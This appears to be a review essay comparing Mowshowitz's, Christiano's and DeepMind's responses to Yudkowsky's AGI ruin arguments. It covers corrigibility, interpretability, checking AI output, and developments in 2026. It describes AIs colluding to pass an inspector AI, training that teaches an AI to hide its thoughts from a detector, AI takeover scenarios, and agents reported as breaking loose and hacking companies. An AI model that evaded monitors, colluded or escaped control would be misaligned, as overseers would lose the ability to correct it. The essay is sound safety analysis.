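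Mowshowitz agrees that corrigibility is unnatural and extremely hard, and says that at least 99% of people need to hear exactly that. For the remaining people, he adds that some humans are partly corrigible, because they care more about keeping a decision procedure working than about whether its decisions go against them. An example is a president who campaigns for reelection as hard as the rules allow, but who accepts a loss, leaves office, and wants future presidents to do the same.

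It also suggests an answer to the second half of MIRI's problem. Other people's decision to shut you down is some evidence that you ought to be shut down, unless you tricked them into it. So an agent that respects the procedure has no reason to manipulate people into shutting it down or leaving it running.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that this kind of corrigibility usually fails when people expect to die, or expect terrible consequences for everyone. He says a constitution has to be a little bit of a suicide pact in order to work, but almost nobody would let it become one in an obvious emergency. He also mentions the film *Black Panther*, where a ruler has to decide whether to accept a challenge under the rules from someone who plainly won't respect them afterwards. He calls the underlying preferences rather incoherent and has no doubt that current methods would break down in an AGI.

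A further difficulty, which he doesn't discuss, is that presidents leave office partly because the army and the courts would remove them if they didn't. A powerful AGI would not face that threat, so it would need to value the procedure more sincerely than most humans ever have to. His example shows that agents can have this kind of preference, but not that the preference would survive without enforcement.

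In #24, the alternative to a corrigible AI is one that nobody needs to correct. Yudkowsky's version is "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), in which the AI does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He considers it far too complicated to get right on the first try. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and predicts that the outcome would have no expected value even if somebody succeeded. He doesn't explain why, so this is hard to assess. He also doubts that an AI nobody can correct would have to be based on CEV, but says he is probably out of his depth.

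### Can people see what an AI is thinking?

Mowshowitz mostly declines to judge interpretability because he didn't have time to evaluate the field's claims of progress. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to put a chosen property inside a network or check that it is there (#17), and that nobody knows what goes on in the "giant inscrutable matrices" (#25). Mowshowitz had learned from talking with Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, that people could sometimes identify what a part of a network did, such as detecting a curve in an image. He took this as a sign that checking might be possible, and it made him doubt that AI is as alien as Yudkowsky says in #33.

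A reader who replied to him was less hopeful, saying that as of 2022 people understood some of how image networks perceive things and a little about small language models. For that knowledge to matter in a deadly situation, people would need to watch ideas move through a huge network closely enough to notice it planning to disable its operators. Another reader said that if activity in some part of a network makes the AI less likely to follow a deceptive plan, that part might represent either "this is deceptive" or "the humans will catch this".

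The tools have improved a lot since then, and "no idea" is now too strong. Anthropic's J-lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how small changes in the numbers at one layer affect what comes later, and averages this over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version that sorts the internal states into groups, handles each group separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as an early result. Anthropic already uses internal readouts to investigate misbehaviour, as in the audits for test awareness.

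Two leading teams have moved away from the most ambitious goal, which is to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey says that Anthropic's team used to focus on this but has shifted substantially towards research that can help with safety within about eighteen months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025. Partial readings can catch some problems, but they can't establish that the parts nobody can read contain nothing dangerous, which developers would want to know before running a far stronger system.

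The need for such tools is also growing. In #32 Yudkowsky argues that human words show only the surface of human thought, so training an AI to imitate them won't reproduce the thinking underneath. Mowshowitz objects that humans also have inner machinery for modelling other humans, so an AI that has it could still be imitating human thought. A reader pointed out that imitation would be reassuring only if the AI reached its answers the same way people do, because then it would probably also behave like them in new situations. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, which lets people monitor it, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI also finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

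Even a good detector would have a serious limitation. If developers use it in training and penalise every bad thought it finds, they train the AI partly to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have ones the detector misses (#27). Mowshowitz had already made this point in his reply to #25. If developers use it only to inspect the AI, they can learn not to run a particular system, but not how to build a safe one (#26). He agrees with this too, but notes that knowing one machine not to build "certainly helps". It would help much more if he is right that rivals may not be close behind.

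### Can people check what they couldn't have found?

Yudkowsky says in #28 that people can't foresee all the options a smarter AI considers, or see all the consequences of what it produces. Mowshowitz agrees about the options but only partly about the consequences, because checking something can be much easier than finding it. He suggests that even if an AI were vastly better at mathematics than Terence Tao, Tao could still read its proofs and spot where it had cheated.

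In July 2026 something very close to this happened, and Tao was among those who checked it. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. It says that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. Claude Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which guarantees that it can be reversed near every point. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed as a whole.

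Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, because 1,329 separate coefficients would have to cancel out for a typical map of this kind, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and checks in another such program, Lean, appeared on the day of the announcement.

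Mowshowitz was clearly right about mathematics, and a program like Lean makes his case stronger than he knew. He worried that an unaligned AGI could manipulate anyone who read its output, but a program can check a proof without anyone reading it, as long as people understand the statement it proves.

Most plans can't be checked the way a proof can. A conjecture defines exactly what would count as a counterexample, but nobody can write down a comparable test for whether a new technology will have terrible side effects. Tao also writes that he has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for one of the steps that make the counterexample work. Such a gap would matter a great deal for a machine, though it doesn't for a theorem. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who wouldn't be able to tell from it why the air comes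 out cold.

Mowshowitz accepts most of this. He says people probably couldn't check designs for nanotechnology, and he agrees with #29 that they can't inspect an AGI's outputs and know whether the real-world results will be good, at least for the outputs that matter most. But he thinks there are practical plans that people could understand once they saw them, even though nobody would have come up with them. That seems likely, though at #30 he left open whether such plans are enough for a pivotal act.

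### Could several AIs keep each other in check?

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave humans out (#34), even if people set one to check another's work (#35). In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a nanosystem, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips inspects it. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any inspector that lets the design through. The deal works only if the inspector can verify the commitment, for example by reasoning about the designer's code, and humans can't do that reliably.

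Mowshowitz agrees with both points. He also agrees that keeping a sufficiently strong AGI sealed off from the world won't work (#36). But he admits that #34 won't persuade anyone who doesn't already believe it, and one reader asked what had persuaded him. The reader suggested that if AI improved slowly, AIs would develop under human laws and norms and might keep to them. Another reader answered that AIs would obey the law while they were too weak to win a fight, but could agree on new rules among themselves once they were collectively stronger than humanity, however long they had lived under the old ones.

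This answer assumes that the AIs' goals conflict with human survival, and it is a good one if they do. It gives a reason to think that many unaligned AIs would be no safer than one, but not that AIs which had come to care about people would turn on them.

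## How does his answer compare with the other replies?

On 19 June 2022, six days after Mowshowitz's commentary, Paul Christiano published his own reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers. He could therefore judge the technical points with expertise that Mowshowitz lacked. Christiano (2022) lists nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements, and states most of the disagreements without arguing for them.

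He agrees with Yudkowsky on several grim points. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup and without any warning that everyone accepts. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of AI starting to have a large impact. He also agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, but the response to COVID made him less confident.

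In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, rated Yudkowsky's points on a scale from agree to disagree. They published the results with anonymous comments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Some worked from the original arguments, and others from summaries of a sentence or two. They often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied about the danger, and wished they had scored the two separately.

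### How much can people learn beforehand?

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the first critical try has to succeed, but complains that Yudkowsky often slides from this to saying that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot from small-scale models of alignment failures, from theoretical questions they can't yet answer, and from standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. But companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time, which he thinks makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

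Yudkowsky concedes in #3 that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, so the complaint is a little unfair to him. It applies better to Mowshowitz, who says in M9 that you can't learn whether your solution works from an attempt that can't kill you. Even if he is right, researchers can still learn from such an attempt that a solution doesn't work, and they are better off once they have ruled out many bad methods.

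Mowshowitz and Christiano's largest technical disagreement is over M4, the claim that safety methods for weak AI fail on powerful AI. Mowshowitz accepts it outright. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI involves one drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training a system as it gradually improves. On this view, a method only has to keep working through a small increase in capability, after which developers can adjust it.

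In 2026, a critic of this view imagined an AI whose ability is 50 units below the level at which it could take over and rises by one unit a month. The danger stays at zero for fifty months and then starts to climb, although ability grows at the same rate throughout. Developers would have fifty months of evidence that their methods worked, all of it from systems that could not have taken over. So gradual progress makes M4 less likely but doesn't refute it.

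Christiano agrees with Mowshowitz that people can study deception early. He adds that if developers fail to solve deception, they die anyway, and if they solve it, they can then study the problems it was hiding. This is a good answer for problems that deception hides, but it doesn't help with problems that weaker systems don't have at all, the ones Mowshowitz fears most.

Some failures have since happened outside the laboratory. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI only partly admitted this at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the first announcements had understated how bad things were. People survived these failures and can learn from them, as Christiano expected. The slow disclosure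 also fits his view that much of the difficulty lies with institutions.

### Will one developer be far ahead?

Mowshowitz's main doubt was about M3, and he found some hope in the possibility that one developer might gain a long lead. Christiano's reply doesn't support that hope. He expects AI systems to improve AI the way human researchers do, getting gradually better at it with no crucial threshold. He also criticises Yudkowsky for having expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Mowshowitz himself says that groups tend to finish close together when improvements are incremental. If Christiano is right about how progress works, the rivals in #4 are probably close behind. Leads since then have been a few months, which fits Christiano's view better.

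Christiano worries less about close rivals because he doesn't think the leader has to stop them by force. But he has since become very worried about theft. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their research secrets and model weights. He fears that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. This is close to the argument about stolen code that Mowshowitz doubted in 2022.

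Mowshowitz still thinks a lead matters somewhat. In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warns that new AI abilities may have terrifying consequences, and that the danger would be greater if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. But several American firms share that lead, so none can count on the quiet years he once imagined for a single developer.

### Does anyone have to perform a pivotal act?

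Mowshowitz accepts that somebody has to perform a pivotal act and hopes for one that needs no dangerous AI. Christiano thinks the whole idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the risk to skeptics, and using up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

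Christiano also finds Yudkowsky's version politically unrealistic. A lab powerful enough to restrict everybody's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. He thinks winning such restrictions through ordinary policy work would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is overall.

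The DeepMind team agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but objected to the assumption that a few people would do it in a single unilateral act. One member thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards, because the tiny group is the people who want to build a very ambitious AGI, and most of the world would support not building it. Others thought limited AI systems could help people cooperate.

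Yudkowsky argued in #7 that the people who need stopping don't want to be stopped. Persuasion avoids the need for overwhelming power by changing what they want, so it is a real alternative to anything Mowshowitz considered under M2. But it depends on governments and companies changing course in time, and Christiano himself lists "don't build powerful AI" among the hard policy problems, the kind on which countries have often failed to cooperate.

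### Can AI help before it becomes lethal?

Christiano also hopes that AI will help with alignment research, a hope Mowshowitz mostly doesn't share. He expects AI to contribute to research in small ways, such as suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, it should also greatly speed up alignment work. He doesn't expect early systems to hide their abilities and wait, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He also thinks developers will probably train these systems on small tasks with quick feedback and combine those skills in large projects, a possibility he thinks Yudkowsky overlooks in #11.

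None of this works unless people can check what the AI produces. Mowshowitz thinks they can for mathematics and some practical plans. Christiano goes much further and says that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every domain. His claim is probably too strong, because it fits ordinary research, where mistakes usually show up eventually, better than research by a system that may be trying to fool its readers.

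Mowshowitz believes that a much smarter AGI could talk people into anything, which would make its research hard to trust. Christiano answers that an AI may well surpass people at research before it surpasses them at manipulation, because developers will train it mainly for research, give it tools made for research, and have many copies work together. He adds, with little confidence, that research is probably the easier area in which to surpass humans, since evolution did so little to prepare them for it. The reader who proposed having a sealed AI write an alignment textbook relied on a similar assumption, but Christiano gives better reasons for it.

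AI has done major research while people are still in charge. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. This is strong evidence that AI can be very useful before it is lethal, but weaker evidence about alignment research, which can't be checked automatically the way a Lean proof can.

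People debating this in 2026 disagreed about how good AI was at safety research. One argued that models were good at software because answers there are easy to check, but poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another replied that the published results of automated safety research were already stronger than those of automated capabilities research, partly because many safety experiments need less computing power. Someone objected that these results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence, but the person who cited them disagreed.

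Mowshowitz has sided with Yudkowsky here. In *Book Review*, about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls OpenAI's plan to have AI solve alignment extremely terrible, because an AI good enough to solve the hard problems would already have to be dangerous. He thinks having AIs work on interpretability helps but isn't a strategy. Patel reports that Christiano still hopes AIs will work out the solution while they are speeding up AI research. This seems to be the most important disagreement between Mowshowitz and Christiano today, though both are quite alarmed.

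### Corrigibility and the missing plan

Mowshowitz agrees that corrigibility is unnatural and extremely hard, while Christiano thinks people mostly don't know how hard it is. Christiano says MIRI's failure to find a formula for it is little evidence that it can't work, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. The whole world had put very little effort into alignment by then. Christiano's argument is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's use of MIRI's failure as evidence, but it gives no reason to expect success.

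The DeepMind team largely agreed with Yudkowsky that corrigibility goes against consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions purely for their results. But one member denied that every capable AI tends towards pure consequentialism, and the team hoped to avoid building systems that are too consequentialist. They would need an AI like the president in Mowshowitz's example, who leaves office after losing an election because he cares about the procedure as well as the result. The team was more hopeful than Mowshowitz that people could build such an AI.

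By 2026, AI agents usually accepted new instructions mid-task, and someone reviewing Yudkowsky's points that year took this as evidence against #23. A critic replied that these agents don't yet pursue goals very coherently and may become less willing to accept correction as they become more coherent. This fits Mowshowitz's expectation that partial corrigibility breaks down under pressure, so the good behaviour of current agents is only weak evidence against #23.

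Christiano and Mowshowitz largely agree about plans. Both doubt that surviving worlds must have the kind of plan Yudkowsky demands in #42. Christiano says Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have an accurate picture of what successful plans look like. Christiano would still like a clearer plan well in advance, because a severe problem that emerged quickly would leave little time to improvise.

Christiano is much harsher about #41, where Yudkowsky calls it a bad sign that nobody else wrote the list. Mowshowitz mostly accepts this as part of M6 and suggests reasons why capable people might have kept quiet. Christiano says that some people had already spoken up. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had published a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. He counts at least ten difficulties in it that are as serious as Yudkowsky's, about half of which Yudkowsky also lists. For example,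 an AI that already contains a good model of a human can reuse it to predict people's judgements, and so copy their mistakes. The report is better evidence against M6 than anything in the commentary, because readers can check it themselves.

Another researcher commented that they had privately written a list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post appeared, and that much of it matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" The exchange suggests that Mowshowitz was right that people's silence in this field is weak evidence of what they think.

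Christiano's broadest criticism is that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but is far more confident than his arguments justify. He says that if twenty years of experience had given Yudkowsky better intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions, and he offers to make his own to compare. Mowshowitz takes even Yudkowsky's ranting as evidence, whereas Christiano wants a record of successful forecasts before he gives Yudkowsky's confidence much weight.

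### Did the DeepMind team share his doubts?

The DeepMind team named the points on which its members most agreed with Yudkowsky, most disagreed with him, or were most divided among themselves. Mowshowitz took a clear position on several of these points.

| Point | Mowshowitz in 2022 | DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| #4: the world can't just decide not to build AGI | Doubts the two-year deadline behind it | Divided |
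| #6: someone must perform a pivotal act | Accepts | Among the most disputed |
| #7: no weak AI could perform one | Unsure | Divided |
| #18: high ratings don't show that an answer is aligned | Accepts | Among the most accepted |
| #22: alignment has no simple core | Unconvinced | Divided |
| #23: corrigibility is unnatural | Accepts | Among the most accepted |
| #30: no output that people can check is enough | Plausible, but unconvinced | Divided |
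| #33: AI thinks in utterly alien ways | Doubtful | Divided |
| #35: several AIs can act as one | Accepts | Divided |
| #39: nobody knows how to teach people to spot lethal problems | More optimistic | Among the most disputed |
| #42: surviving worlds have a plan | Rejects the standard | Among the most disputed |

Mowshowitz, an outsider, was unsure about many of the same points as the specialists, which is some evidence that he judged the argument well despite his lack of training. His reasons sometimes differed from theirs. On #4, the team discussed whether companies and countries could cooperate, and one member thought that cooperation among Western labs alone might provide enough time. On #39, most of the team thought that researchers could make progress without generating every argument themselves, so they saw less need for the training Mowshowitz wanted.

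Eight people from one company are a small sample. They also weren't fully independent of Christiano, since some of their comments refer readers to his arguments.

### What has changed since 2022?

A reviewer who was not an alignment researcher went back over the list in 2026 and ended up more impressed by Christiano and less impressed by Yudkowsky. Christiano had described fairly well how developers would train AI on many short tasks and use it alongside human researchers. Many of Yudkowsky's claims depended on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which made them hard to test against any existing system. The reviewer also thought governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious, and noted that Yudkowsky and Soares now call for a worldwide ban themselves.

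Several readers disputed this. One pointed out that in #4 Yudkowsky says restraint only delays the deadline, which is compatible with wanting a treaty. Another thought the gap between the two men's records was real but modest. That reader also reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to the slow transition he had once expected, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The criticism of vagueness still seems fair, though an argument can be true even if it is hard to test.

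Christiano, who wrote the best-known moderate reply to Yudkowsky, has become much more alarmed about timing. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano now wants the leading labs to pause part of their work.

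Mowshowitz doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point revision of his commentary, but he has restated his position on its main claims. In *Book Review* he accepts the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with one change, adding "probably" before "dies". He still holds that the solution has to work on the first try and that earlier experiments are a poor guide to whether it will. He still hopes for a way out that nobody has published, and writes, "I do have ideas." Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a more critical review of the book, counts him among the bloggers who recommend it but are much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares.

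He has more to say about policy than he did in 2022, when he could find almost nothing useful for a US president to do. In *Book Review* he wants governments to start building the ability to negotiate and enforce a treaty in case they need one, and to learn enough about AI to know when they do. He doesn't endorse the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because he isn't convinced it is the only way to survive, and he thinks a pause by only one side would not help at present.

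YesPress' online profile *Zvi Mowshowitz* puts his probability of catastrophic or existential outcomes from AI at 60–70%, without giving a source. The figure is consistent with his "probably", but it isn't directly comparable with Christiano's 50%, which assumes that developers go as fast as they can. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AIs able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year. A week later, in his Thanksgiving newsletter, he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".
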